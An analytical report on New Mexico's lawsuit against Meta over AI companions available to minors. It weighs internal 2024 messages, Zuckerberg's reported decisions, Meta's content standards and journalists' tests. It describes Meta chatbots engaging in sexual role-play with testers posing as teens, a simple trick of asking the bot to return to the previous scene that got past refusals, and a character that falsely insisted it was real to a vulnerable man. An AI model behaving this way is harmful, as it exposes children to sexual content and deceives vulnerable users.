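# The New Mexico court filings on Zuckerberg and Meta's AI companions for minors

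## Meta's AI companions and New Mexico's lawsuit

In January 2026 New Mexico made public internal messages from early 2024 at Meta, which runs Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), the state alleged that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had let minors use AI companions after safety staff warned that these chatbots could hold sexual conversations. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called that account inaccurate and selective (IBTimes UK, *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*). The dispute matters because Meta had opened its chatbots to anyone aged 13 or over and the messages bear on who inside the company set the limits.

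An AI companion is a chatbot with a name and a personality, built for ongoing social conversation rather than answering questions. Meta calls its companions "AI characters".

### The chatbots

Meta introduced its assistant, Meta AI, and more than two dozen AI characters on 27 September 2023 (Axios, *Meta debuts new AI assistant and chatbots*, 2023). A month later, Meta (2023) told US Senator Edward Markey in a letter that Meta AI could search the web through Microsoft's Bing and generate images from written prompts. The characters, by then 28, had "more personality, opinions, and interests". Meta was testing the assistant and the characters with US users of WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, with a minimum age of 13.

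Markey had objected on the day of the launch. He asked Meta to keep minors away from the chatbots and asked whether the company had studied their social and emotional effects on young people. Meta answered that question with a list of safeguards but named no study.

The assistant spread to more countries from April 2024, according to the Australian eSafety Commissioner's *Meta AI*. On 29 July 2024, Meta (2024) began to open AI Studio to the US public, letting users make their own characters. They choose a name, personality, tone, avatar and tagline, and can keep the character private, share it with friends, or make it public on Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp or the web. Meta's examples were harmless: a chef's guide to local dining customs, a dog that gives affirmations, and a stress ball to talk to after work. Instagram creators could also create AI versions of themselves to answer fans'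 messages.

Meta's announcement invited "anyone" to make a character and gave no separate age limit. By late April 2025, the company had restricted access. 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio* describes tests in which accounts with a birth date under 18 got an error page instead of AI Studio, while adult accounts still got in. A few days earlier, The Wall Street Journal had reported that some AI Studio chatbots talked about sex with accounts presented as children's.

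Teenagers could meet characters written by Meta or by strangers. *Meta AI*, a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, lists "Big sis Billie" and "Older bro Zach" among Meta's own characters, along with celebrity voices such as John Cena's and Kristen Bell's. Meta supplied the language model that wrote every character's replies, so strangers' characters also ran within limits that Meta chose.

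### Where a restriction can act

In this report, a guardrail is any rule, filter, access limit or setting that restricts what a chatbot does or who may use it. Guardrails for minors depend on knowing a user's age. Meta uses the birthday a user enters, but it also estimates age. *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025), by the head of Instagram and Meta's chief AI officer, says the company applies its teen protections to accounts it suspects belong to teens, even when the user claims to be an adult.

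Meta has less information for estimating the ages of younger teenagers than of older ones, a problem that Judge Bryan Biedscheid, who heard the New Mexico case, discussed in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). People near 18 tend to have a driving licence, a passport or a history of purchases, but people near 13 have little of that. A federal privacy law protecting children under 13 also restricts the data Meta would need to train a better age estimator for the youngest users. Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation, notes that Meta AI has a minimum age of 13 but no strong age verification.

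Once Meta has assigned an age to an account, it can decide which AI characters the account may open. The characters it launched in 2023 were open to users aged 13 and over. By October 2025, according to Mosseri and Wang, teens could use only a limited group of characters that kept to subjects like education, sports and hobbies. In January 2026 Meta announced that it would pause teens' access to characters worldwide, but not their access to its AI assistant.

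Meta has written rules for what the AI characters available to teens may say. Developers use such content standards in training, to mark which replies a model should learn to give, and in testing, to grade its replies. Testing includes red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system break its rules. Meta's document was titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". GenAI is the company's name for its generative AI products and for the group that builds them. Reuters revealed the document's contents in August 2025. In a second letter to Zuckerberg, Markey (2025) quoted the most damaging passage, which allowed a chatbot to hold a romantic conversation with a child. Meta said that the passage was an error. Markey requested a copy of the document and asked how Meta had approved it and whether its red teams worked from it.

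In its 2023 letter, Meta described algorithms that scan the model's replies and block harmful ones before the user sees them. These filters help when the model breaks its rules, but not when the rules themselves are wrong, because someone has to define what counts as harmful.

Parental controls let a parent see, limit or switch off a child's use of the chatbots. In 2023 Meta offered little of this. It notified parents the first time their teen talked to an AI, initially on Messenger. In the 2024 messages, staff argued about an off switch, among other things. According to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, Zuckerberg opposed explicit conversations with minors but also rejected parental controls. Meta announced a switch for one-on-one chats with characters in October 2025, but the Associated Press (2025) pointed out that it would not turn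 off the assistant. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* that parents who have supervision turned on can now also see which topics a teen raised in the app over the past seven days, but not the conversations.

### One request, two birthdays

Take a 14-year-old who wants a romantic conversation with a chatbot, under the rules as Meta described them in October 2025.

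If the account carries the child's real age, every safeguard can apply. The account comes under teen protections, and the child can't use characters with a romantic theme or AI Studio. The child could still make the request to a permitted character, such as one that talks about football. Meta said in August 2025, in a statement that PC Gamer reprinted, that it was training its AIs not to engage with teens on such topics, so the model should decline. If it doesn't, a filter may still catch the reply. A parent with supervision turned on can see that the child is chatting with characters and can cap the time spent in the app. The off switch would have gone further, but in October 2025 it was still only a plan.

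If the same child has an account with a birth date that makes its owner 19, only Meta's age estimate can keep the child out of the adult product. If the system flags the user as a likely teen, the account gets the protections just described. Otherwise, the child can open adult characters, including those made by strangers, and the model answers under the rules for adults. The filter isn't meant to stop romantic replies to a 19-year-old. Parental supervision doesn't help either, since Meta built it for teen accounts and the system treats this one as an adult's. The child might still mention being 14 in the conversation, but the chatbot's response would depend on its training. Markey asked about a similar case, namely whether a chatbot would stop or flag a conversation if the user turned out to be under 13.

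Before August 2025, children lying about their age was only part of the problem. Under the passage Markey quoted, Meta's written standards allowed romantic replies to children, so a child who had given a true birthday could receive one without any guardrail failing.

In the reverse case, an adult asks a chatbot to play a minor. Checking the user's age doesn't prevent this, so prevention depends on the content standards, the filters and any limits Meta sets on the characters people can make. Meta's staff used "U18", short for "under 18", for both users and the characters chatbots play, so it helps to check which one a given message refers to.

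### The complaint of December 2023

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta and Zuckerberg in a state court in Santa Fe on 5 December 2023. The suit followed an undercover investigation that used decoy accounts of children aged 14 and younger. Torrez's office said these accounts received sexually explicit images, according to Quartz's *Facebook parent sued by New Mexico*. Torrez alleged that Facebook and Instagram failed to shield underage users from child sexual abuse material and let adults solicit sexual images from them. In a statement quoted in Bend Bulletin's *Facebook parent sued by New Mexico* (2023), he called the platforms "prime locations for predators". He also claimed that Meta had made them addictive by design. Thirty-three other attorneys general had made a similar claim in a suit filed that October, which New Mexico did not join.

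Torrez's complaint dealt with who could contact children and what the platforms showed them. It did not cover chatbots; Meta AI was ten weeks old when he sued. The parties released more of the complaint's text in January 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the new passages, which drew on employee messages and presentations from 2020 and 2021, concerned strangers contacting children on Instagram and "people you may know", a feature that suggests new connections.

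Meta's employees wrote the messages about AI companions in the months after Torrez sued. Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* notes that the state obtained them through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant records. Zuckerberg was no longer a party when the messages became public. The judge had dismissed him as a defendant on 30 May 2024 and let the case against Meta continue, according to Tech Policy Press's case tracker. The jury and the judge therefore had only Meta's liability to decide, whatever the messages show about his part in the decisions.

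### Two claims and two phases

Torrez sued under two bodies of law, and the court tried the two sets of claims separately. Under the Unfair Practices Act (UPA), New Mexico's consumer protection law, the jury had to decide whether Meta had misled people, through statements or omissions, about the characteristics and risks of its platforms. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $5,000. To count violations, jurors had to decide how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used a platform because they were not properly informed of the alleged risks, or would not have used it if they had been. That phase ran from 2 February to 24 March 2026 and ended in a verdict against Meta.

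The other claim was public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the general public. Biedscheid used an example from an older case: pollution is a public nuisance if it kills the fish in a navigable stream and everyone in the community loses the right to fish there, but not merely because it deprives fifty or a hundred landowners along a stream of its water. The state therefore had to show harm beyond individual users, for example to schools, hospitals and the police. Biedscheid heard this phase without a jury from 4 to 22 May 2026. He had kept most of the nuisance evidence out of the jury trial to avoid confusing jurors.

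The usual remedy for a nuisance is abatement, which is whatever the court orders a party to do or pay for to end it. Huamani and Schuettler (2026) report in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that Biedscheid's August 2026 order includes limits on chatbots, but that these limits apply only in New Mexico and Meta has said it will appeal.

Both claims had to overcome Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. To address this, the state's lawyers deliberately sued Meta over its own conduct in designing its products rather than as a publisher, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). Biedscheid accepted that approach for the nuisance claim but did not separately discuss whether a chatbot's reply counts as content supplied by others. The argument that it does looks weak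 to an outsider when Meta wrote the character, since Meta's model composes the words. User-made characters are a harder case because a user helps define the character.

### Allegations, exhibits, verdicts and findings

Statements from a lawsuit differ in weight, as those about Meta's "people you may know" feature show. Torrez alleged that the feature connected adults with children. An allegation is what one side says it can prove. An exhibit is a document or other item that a party puts before the court. One exhibit was an internal chat from October 2020 in which a Meta employee blamed the feature for 80% of rule-breaking connections between adults and minors. The chat is good evidence that the employee wrote this, but weaker evidence that the figure was right. Witnesses add testimony, which the other side can challenge. Before trial, a party can file a motion in limine, which asks the judge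 to keep certain evidence or subjects from the jury.

A verdict is the jury's answer to the questions it was asked. In March 2026, the jury decided that Meta had violated the UPA 75,000 times, but the verdict does not show how jurors judged any particular exhibit. A finding is a judge's own conclusion about a fact, usually given with the evidence for it. Judge Biedscheid found that Meta's platforms recommend vulnerable children's accounts to adult predators when the algorithms predict that this will produce engagement.

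The 2024 messages about AI companions became public as attachments to a court filing. The state alleges that Zuckerberg drove the decisions described in them, but part of the evidence is second-hand, consisting of employees telling each other what the leadership had decided.

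## January to March 2024: what staff warned and what Zuckerberg is said to have decided

In January 2024, weeks after New Mexico sued Meta, the company's head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, objected to romantic chatbots that pose as minors. In a message that Reuters quoted from the state's filing, Sinha did not think it "advisable or defensible" to build and market "a product that creates U18 romantic AI's for adults". "U18" described the chatbot's character and the user was an adult, so the objection applied even if no child took part in the conversation.

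Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, replied to Sinha and agreed. Davis thought safety staff should push to stop adults from creating such companions because "it sexualizes minors". That objection would apply even if Meta could check every user's age correctly.

Sinha wrote about a product that creates characters, which fits AI Studio better than the 28 ready-made characters Meta was already testing. If Sinha did mean AI Studio, child safety staff had raised the problem six months before Meta opened the tool to the US public, while the company could still change the design to address it. Reuters dates the companions' release to early 2024, but the first characters had been open to American 13-year-olds since the previous autumn, so staff were arguing about a product that some teenagers could already use.

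### February: a relayed view and a meeting

In February, an unnamed employee reported that Zuckerberg believed adults should not be able to interact with "U18 AIs for romance purposes" and that Meta should keep its companions out of sexually "explicit" conversations with at least younger teens.

Zuckerberg reportedly agreed with Sinha and Davis about characters that play minors, and he may have gone a little further. Davis wanted to stop adults from creating under-age romantic characters, while the February message is about adults interacting with them. A ban on interaction would also cover characters made by somebody else, including Meta.

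In Reuters' paraphrase, Zuckerberg wanted explicit conversation restricted for "at least younger teens", with no age specified. The message as reported doesn't show whether he wanted the same restriction for 16- and 17-year-olds, opposed it or never addressed it. The restriction also applied only to explicit conversation, so a chatbot could have told a 14-year-old it was in love without breaking it, as long as it went no further.

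The other February document is a meeting summary dated the 20th. The Western Journal, a conservative US news site, dates the meeting to the 24th, but this report uses Reuters' date. According to the summary, Zuckerberg wanted to "allow adults to engage in racier conversation on topics like sex". He thought Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed" and wanted the "narrative" to rest on "general principles of choice and non-censorship".

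This last remark may be about public relations, since a "narrative" is how a company explains a policy, and it can settle the policy on other grounds. "Less restrictive than proposed" is about the policy itself and is the most damaging phrase in the summary, but Reuters did not report what had been proposed. Staff might have proposed limits for teenagers, adults or both, so the phrase does not establish that Zuckerberg decided to relax the rules for children, or that he meant only adults. The only specific loosening Reuters quotes concerns adults, but the surrounding messages are mostly about minors, which makes the state's suspicion reasonable.

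Reuters gives only the month for the unnamed employee's message, so the message may describe the same meeting. If it does, the two documents should not count as independent confirmation of each other. They are at least compatible, since someone can want to keep explicit chatbots from younger teens and romantic under-age characters from adults, and still want looser rules for adults who talk to adult characters.

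### March: the off switch and the romance chatbots

In March 2024 two employees, whom Reuters doesn't name, discussed a decision that had gone against those arguing for safety measures. One wrote that they had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the leaders of the GenAI group had "pushed back stating Mark decision".

On its own, the phrase "Mark decision" could mean that Zuckerberg had decided against the controls or that the decision was his to make. Aaj News, which ran the Reuters text, changed it to "Mark's decision", which leans towards the second meaning. But Reuters describes the exchange as stating that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for the chatbots, so the first meaning is better supported.

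The control staff wanted "to turn GenAI off" would presumably have covered the general assistant as well as the characters. In October 2025, nineteen months after the argument, Mosseri and Wang announced a switch for parents that covered only chats with characters.

An off switch works even when the other guardrails fail, though it doesn't change the model's replies or help teenagers whose parents never open the settings. Rejecting the switch left families relying on Meta's judgement about content while Meta's own staff were disputing that judgement.

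The reported messages don't include a reason for the rejection. The principle of "choice" in the February summary doesn't explain it, since an off switch would have given parents a choice they lacked. Meta may have had an innocent reason, such as wanting to finish another control first or thinking few parents would use the switch, but it did not offer one when the messages came out.

The same two employees also wrote that staff were working on "Romance AI chatbots" that Meta would allow users under 18 to use. This was a very different product from the one Sinha objected to in January, because here the minor is a real user. Reuters' account doesn't explain what "romance" was to include, and work under way in March doesn't prove that Meta released the chatbots. Still, people at Meta were apparently planning romantic chatbots for teenagers, which is worse than failing to prevent them. That also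 makes it harder to accept Meta's later explanation that the passage on romance with children in its content standards was an error.

### Clegg's email

Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global policy until early 2025, called the company's approach to sexualised AI companions unwise, according to Reuters' paraphrase of an email in the court documents. He was concerned that sexual interaction could become teenagers' main use of the companions. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for", he asked, adding that a "societal backlash" was inevitable.

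Clegg was the most senior objector named in the filing's messages, and he worked outside the child safety team. His argument was largely about reputation. He treated sexual use by teenagers as a likely result of the product rather than misuse by a few. If that happened, his warning would make it hard for Meta to claim that nobody had foreseen it.

The email is weaker evidence about Zuckerberg because Reuters doesn't give its date or recipient. It is unclear whether it was sent before or after the February meeting, or whether Zuckerberg read the warning. Clegg, Sinha and Davis did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

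### Five questions in one headline

Reuters reported that some safety staff objected in general to Meta building chatbots for companionship, including sexual and romantic interaction. The messages also cover five separate decisions. The table lists each one alongside what the filing's documents, as Reuters described them, attribute to Zuckerberg.

| Question | What staff wanted | Zuckerberg's reported position | How directly the evidence reaches him |
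|---|---|---|---|
| Adults having romances with characters that play minors | Sinha and Davis wanted to stop adults creating these characters | Against: adults should not be able to interact with them | An unnamed employee relayed his view |
| Explicit sexual talk with minors who use the chatbots | Safety staff objected to sexual companions; no specific proposal on age has been reported | Against it for younger teens at least; nothing reported on older teens | The same employee relayed his view |
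| Romantic but not explicit talk with minors | Safety staff objected to romantic companions | None reported; the block he reportedly wanted covered explicit talk | Nobody attributes a decision to him; two employees wrote that staff were building such chatbots |
| Racier talk for adults | Probably something stricter, but the proposal is not public | In favour | A meeting summary by an unnamed writer |
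| A parental off switch | Staff "pushed hard" for one | Against | An employee repeated what GenAI's leaders had said |

The best-known quotations, from Sinha and Davis, belong in the top row. They are about adults and fictional minors, and Zuckerberg reportedly agreed with them on that point. Much of the story's impact as it spread came from people missing this.

Creative Collaboration's *Court documents show Meta safety teams sent warnings about romantic AI conversations* (2026), a repost of a Mashable article, says Sinha and Davis agreed on safeguards against sexually explicit interactions by users under 18, but their quoted messages are about a different danger. The Western Journal went further. Its headline accused Zuckerberg of knowingly pushing ahead with what Sinha and Davis opposed, though according to the February message he opposed it too. Aaj News used "court says" in its headline,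 but no court had ruled on the messages; the state had filed them and made an allegation.

Reuters made the confusion more likely. Its article says staff were worried about romantic scenarios between adults and minors, "referred to as 'U18s'", and a hurried reader will picture real minors. Its headline says Zuckerberg "blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors". That fits the off switch reasonably well but fits poorly with his reported position on explicit talk with younger teens, which he is said to have wanted to curb. Engadget's coverage was better than most because it kept explicit conversation and parental controls separate.

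When the Sinha and Davis quotations are put in their proper place, the case against Zuckerberg loses its most shocking line. The remaining case is less sensational but better supported. Employees specifically requested an off switch, and according to the evidence, Zuckerberg refused it.

The evidence against Meta on romance with minors is good, but the case against Zuckerberg himself rests on inference. No reported message shows him approving romance chatbots for teenagers. But he reportedly had opinions about explicit talk with younger teens, about adults and under-age characters, and about how racy adult conversations could be. Given that level of detail, it would be a little strange if he had never considered whether a chatbot could play a teenager's boyfriend or girlfriend. Most likely, he ruled out explicit content and either accepted or ignored anything milder. This is a guess based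 on the pattern of his reported opinions, and a single email from him could show it to be wrong.

Racier talk for adults is the least troubling of the five, since adults may lawfully discuss sex with a chatbot. It affects children only because looser rules for adults make it more harmful to mistake a child's account for an adult's. It is not known whether anyone raised this risk on 20 February.

### Evidence at second hand

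Reuters noted that none of the documents cited in the filing is a message or memo by Zuckerberg. They report his views secondhand. The vague remark about being less restrictive comes from a meeting summary and may have been relayed by only one person, the note-taker. The most damaging claim, about parental controls, comes from the March exchange and was relayed at least twice. GenAI's leaders said what Zuckerberg had decided, and an employee then repeated it to a colleague.

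Each person who relayed Zuckerberg's decision could have distorted it. Citing the chief executive can quickly end an argument, so the GenAI leaders had a motive to make his decision sound firmer than it was. The employee had lost the argument and may have simplified the account of how that happened. A note-taker can record a passing comment as a firm position.

But the writers had little reason to invent anything. They were telling colleagues where a project stood, and colleagues who acted on a false report would soon have found out. The lawsuit had been filed by then but did not cover chatbots. The notes also consistently describe Zuckerberg as willing to ban the worst content but otherwise wanting fewer restrictions than staff did.

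Because the messages are second-hand, they are poor evidence of Zuckerberg's exact words, but they are much better evidence of what employees understood their instructions to be. That may matter more for the children using the product. If GenAI's leaders refused an off switch in Zuckerberg's name and nobody corrected them, parents went without one whether or not he was quoted accurately.

Journalists had described the same attitude before the filing became public. Common Dreams, a progressive US news site, quoted a Reuters report from August 2025 that Zuckerberg had scolded managers of generative AI products in meetings with senior executives in 2024. In a letter to Meta quoted by Senator Bennet's office, a group of US senators cited such reporting and complained that the company's leadership had grown impatient with managers for "moving too cautiously" and with safety measures that made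 the chatbots "boring". The Wall Street Journal had reported in April 2025 that Zuckerberg wanted looser limits. According to Engadget, a Meta spokesperson denied at the time that the company had overlooked protections for children and teens, which did not directly address that claim.

These reports are also second-hand and may draw on some of the same disgruntled people, but they add a motive missing from the 2024 messages. If Zuckerberg thought caution was making the chatbots dull, "less restrictive than proposed" looks as much like a product decision as a principle about speech.

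One statement in Zuckerberg's own words resembles the February summary. It comes from a 2025 deposition, sworn testimony recorded before trial, which jurors in New Mexico watched in March 2026. Lee (2026), in *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*, described the deposition as exploring what the architects of Facebook and Instagram knew. One subject was his decision to lift a temporary ban on Instagram filters that imitate plastic surgery. According to the Associated Press text that Newswav carried, he said he cared about "not cracking down on the ways that people can express themselves". He complained of constant pressure to "censor our services", and said the anecdotal examples people gave him had not convinced him there was clear evidence of harm.

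Zuckerberg's testimony was about cosmetic filters, so it can't show what he decided about chatbots. But it makes the meeting summary more credible, because he said much the same thing as "non-censorship" under oath in a similar argument. It also suggests that he regards restrictions as censorship and expects the people who want them to bring clear evidence of harm. The product had barely been released, so safety staff had predictions of harm but could hardly have had clear evidence.

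The idea of censorship also fits limits on chatbots less well than limits on filters. Someone who puts a filter on a selfie is expressing something, but when a companion flirts with a user, Meta's model generates the words, so a rule against flirting restricts Meta's own product. Censorship is still a real concern when it comes to which subjects adults may bring up, but for a 13-year-old, "non-censorship" mostly means letting Meta's model flirt with them.

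The New Mexico First Judicial District Court did not resolve any of this in its August 2026 judgment. Its findings of fact contain one paragraph on chatbots, which relies on testimony from Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, about how adults and adolescents can misuse Meta's chatbots for sexualised interactions and about the dangers to users under 18. The findings do not cite any of the 2024 messages or mention Zuckerberg's part in the decisions.

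### The state's reading

In the filing, the attorney general alleged that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had turned down "the recommendations of its integrity staff" and had failed to set up reasonable guardrails to keep children out of "sexually exploitative conversations" with the chatbots. "Integrity" is Meta's term for work against abuse on its platforms.

The off switch is good evidence for this. Staff recommended it, and it would have let parents prevent such conversations altogether. The company refused, and employees said this was because of Zuckerberg's decision. It is also fair to call the switch a reasonable guardrail, since Meta later announced a narrower version.

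In other respects the sentence is too broad. The unqualified phrase "the recommendations" suggests that Zuckerberg turned down everything safety staff asked for. He reportedly accepted the substance of their requests on adults and under-age characters, and reportedly favoured at least one guardrail against sexual conversations with children, the block on explicit talk with younger teens. It would have been fairer, and still a serious accusation, to say that Meta rejected *some* recommendations and to separate the refusal that employees attributed to Zuckerberg from the romance project, where nobody attributed a refusal to him.

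"Driven by" is a strong phrase to base on notes that other people wrote. The evidence supports it best for parental controls. For romance chatbots, the state would need a document showing that Zuckerberg asked for them, or knew about them and let the work continue.

### Meta's reply

Andy Stone, speaking for Meta, told Reuters that the filing was "yet another example of the New Mexico Attorney General cherry-picking documents", meant "to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". He said that even the selected documents clearly showed Zuckerberg "giving the direction" to keep explicit AIs away from "younger users" and to stop adults from making under-age AIs for romance.

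The February message supports both points, and they correct the impression that Zuckerberg overruled Sinha and Davis about under-age characters. But Stone's wording is a bit more generous than the original. "Younger users" could mean everyone under 18, while Reuters' paraphrase of the message is limited to younger teens "at least". Stone also uses the word "direction" for what the employee relayed as Zuckerberg's belief.

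That change weakens Meta's position somewhat. If Zuckerberg was directing what companions could say and to whom, he was setting the rules, which is a good part of what the state means by "driven by Zuckerberg". Stone also treats an unnamed employee's account of Zuckerberg's views as clear proof of them, which makes it hard for Meta to dismiss the March message about parental controls as hearsay. Both accounts are secondhand, though the March one passed through more people and so is somewhat less reliable.

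Stone's reply doesn't address the off switch or the romance chatbots for under-18s, the two points on which the state's case is strongest. In another statement, which Engadget later added to its story, a Meta representative said that parents had "long been able to see" whether their teens were chatting with AIs on Instagram, and pointed to the controls announced in October 2025 and the pause in teens' access to characters. But seeing that a teen uses a chatbot doesn't let a parent turn it off, and plans from 2025 don't explain a decision in 2024. Meta didn't specifically deny in either statement that Zuckerberg had rejected the switch. This isn't an admission, since companies often decline to argue over individual documents before a trial, though Stone did argue over individual documents when they helped Meta.

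The reply is also a better defence of Zuckerberg than of Meta, which was the only defendant left by the time Stone spoke. If Zuckerberg did tell the company to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users and to stop adults from making romantic under-age characters, it either failed to carry out those instructions or relaxed them afterwards. The Wall Street Journal's tests, published in April 2025, found chatbots engaging in sexual role-play with users of all ages, and sexualised characters that played minors.

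Torrez responded to the charge of cherry-picking when KANW (2026), a public radio station in Albuquerque, covered the start of the trial. He said Meta wanted to accuse the state of picking out particular facts, but "some of the most damning information" would come "from inside Meta itself". He was speaking of the whole case, and his response doesn't answer Stone's complaint, which was about selection. Lawyers select documents when they prepare a case, and a genuine document can still mislead if the page before it is missing.

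Stone didn't support the complaint with an example from outside the filing. The proposal that Zuckerberg found too restrictive would help Meta if it dealt only with adults, as would an email explaining why he turned down the off switch. Those would be Meta's own records. Meta had tried to keep its chatbot records out of the case as irrelevant, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). It was entitled to try, but after resisting handing over the records, it is in a weak position to complain that the public has seen only some of them.

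## 2024 and 2025: how the released chatbots treated minors

Anyone could test how Meta's chatbots behaved with children, without access to the company's internal records, by opening an account with a 13-year-old's birth date and chatting. Reporters began doing this in January 2025, after hearing that Meta staff were worried. They published the results that April in The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025).

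### Hundreds of test conversations

The reporters held hundreds of conversations over several months. Some accounts had a 13-year-old's birth date, and some testers began by stating an age and school grade. One presented as a 14-year-old girl, another as a 43-year-old man. They talked to Meta AI, both in its default voice and in voices licensed from the actors John Cena, Kristen Bell and Judi Dench, and to characters that users had made.

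The article doesn't break down its "hundreds" of chats by age. EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find* describes the testers as posing as 13- to 17-year-olds, but it omits the adult tests. The "hundreds" include those tests, so the figure is not a count of chats with testers posing as minors.

Both Meta AI and the user-made characters took part in sexual role-play with users who had said they were minors, and sometimes steered the conversation toward it. Meta AI routinely worked the user's age into the story. When a tester asked the chatbot using Cena's voice what would happen if police walked in on one such scene, it described the character's arrest and ruined career. So the model could accurately explain why the conduct was criminal, but its training didn't reliably make it refuse.

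Meta AI had guardrails and often refused, or moved testers posing as children on to something tamer, such as building a snowman. But the testers could regularly get past these guardrails by asking the chatbot to go back to the previous scene. This takes no technical skill, and a curious 13-year-old might well try it.

The Journal also tested conversations between adults and characters playing minors. A user-made character that described itself as a high-school student told a 43-year-old user that it lived in his city and suggested meeting at a real café near him. After he gave his age and asked it to direct the story, the character wrote a romantic encounter. In February 2025 the Journal sent Meta transcripts from a sexualised schoolgirl character, which was still available two months later. Sinha and Davis had objected to this kind of product in January 2024.

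Meta's staff had seen similar failures. One employee wrote in an internal note that in several red-teaming examples the AI broke its rules "within a few prompts", even when the tester claimed to be 13.

### A boring chatbot and a veto

The Wall Street Journal traced the looser limits to the 2023 Defcon hacker conference, where contestants tried to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's proved much harder to manipulate than its rivals', but it was also more boring. Product managers afterwards told staff that Zuckerberg was upset with the team for being too cautious. According to people familiar with the episode, this led Meta to make an exception to its ban on explicit content for romantic role-play. Meta went ahead despite staff warnings that the exception would give adults access to sexualised under-age characters, and give minors access to chatbots willing to join in sexual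 fantasies.

In autumn 2024 Zuckerberg reportedly scolded managers for being slow to make the chatbots more humanlike. He wanted to know why the chatbots couldn't use people's profile data in conversation or message users first, and why they needed such strict guardrails. Employees recalled him saying, "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this".

The Journal, citing employees and documents from the time, reported that Zuckerberg at first vetoed a staff proposal to limit "companionship" chatbots to older teens. It also reported that he approved barring registered teen accounts from user-made characters in late 2024, after a long campaign that drew in more senior executives. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards.

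In the 2024 messages, nobody attributed a decision about romance with teenagers to Zuckerberg. The veto partly fills that gap. Companionship and romance differ, but Meta's staff were having trouble separating them. The Journal's sources said people mainly used the characters for companionship, often with romantic overtones, which is close to what Clegg had feared. If the report is right, Zuckerberg preserved younger teens' access to a product that staff had good reason to think would turn romantic.

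Still, the Journal did not date or quote the veto, and Zuckerberg did change his mind. The bar on user-made characters was a real restriction, although it left Meta AI, which could do the same role-play, open to everyone aged 13 and over.

### "Not just fringe, it's hypothetical"

Meta called the tests manipulative and unrepresentative. Its spokesman said the use described was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". According to Dataconomy's *Meta AI caught in unsafe conversations with underage users* (2025), Meta also said sexual content made up 0.02% of the replies that Meta AI and AI Studio gave to users under 18 over 30 days.

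Meta is right that the tests can't show how often teenagers' chats go wrong, because the reporters were looking for failures. The tests do show whether the product would behave this way with a child who asked, and how hard the child would have to push. That is worth knowing about a product offered to 13-year-olds, even if few of them ever push. The spokesman's claim that people spent "hours" manipulating the chatbots is also hard to reconcile with the employee's reference to a "few prompts".

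Meta's 0.02% is a share of replies, so it doesn't show how many children received sexual ones. Suppose a million teenagers each got 100 replies in a month. Then 20,000 replies would be sexual. If each went to a different teenager, 2% of the teenagers would have received one. If the sexual replies came in conversations containing 20 each, and no teenager had more than one such conversation, only 1,000 teenagers, or 0.1%, would have received any. The figure also depends on what Meta counted as sexual, and it presumably leaves out children whose accounts have an adult's birth date. Even a small share could mean many children, since nearly a billion people used Meta AI each month, according to a letter from state attorneys general that the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) published.

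At least one documented case came from ordinary use rather than a test. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man with cognitive problems after a stroke, came across "Big sis Billie" on Messenger. His first message was the single letter "T". He never asked for romantic role-play, but the character flirted, repeatedly assured him it was real and gave him an address. He fell on his way to meet it in March 2025 and died three days later. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* includes his story among several others. The transcript shows that a Meta character could turn romantic with very little encouragement. He was an adult, so his case is only indirect evidence about children, but teenagers could talk to Big sis Billie too.

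### The rules behind the replies

Jeff Horwitz, who wrote the Journal's article, had moved to Reuters by August 2025, when he published his story on Meta's content standards document. The document was more than 200 pages long and classified chatbot replies as acceptable or unacceptable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

Under the standards, a trainer who saw a chatbot flirt with a child, within certain limits, had no reason to mark the reply as wrong. The standards did not instruct chatbots to flirt with children, and they warned that replies they called "acceptable" were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

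Much of the document paired examples of permitted and forbidden replies. For the request "kids fighting", Meta AI could produce a picture of a boy punching a girl, but not a realistic one of a small girl impaling another. It could refuse a request for a topless picture of Taylor Swift by showing her with an enormous fish. Such examples define limits for trainers more precisely than a general ban on violence or nudity would.

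The section on children used the same method and, according to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*, covered users who describe themselves as children. It allowed "romantic or sensual" conversation. Belanger (2025) explained in *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids* that a chatbot could declare its love to a child but could not suggest that the love was about to become physical. The permitted examples already included a good deal of physical intimacy, so this line was less clear than it sounds.

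The standards also prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, but allowed praise of a child's attractiveness, in one example an eight-year-old's. Reuters did not report a similar ban for those aged 13 to 17. If there was none, the teenagers Meta allowed to use its platforms had less protection on this point than the younger children it was supposed to keep out.

### Was it an error?

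Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone called the examples and notes "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said those policies banned sexualising children and sexual role-play between adults and minors, but admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent.

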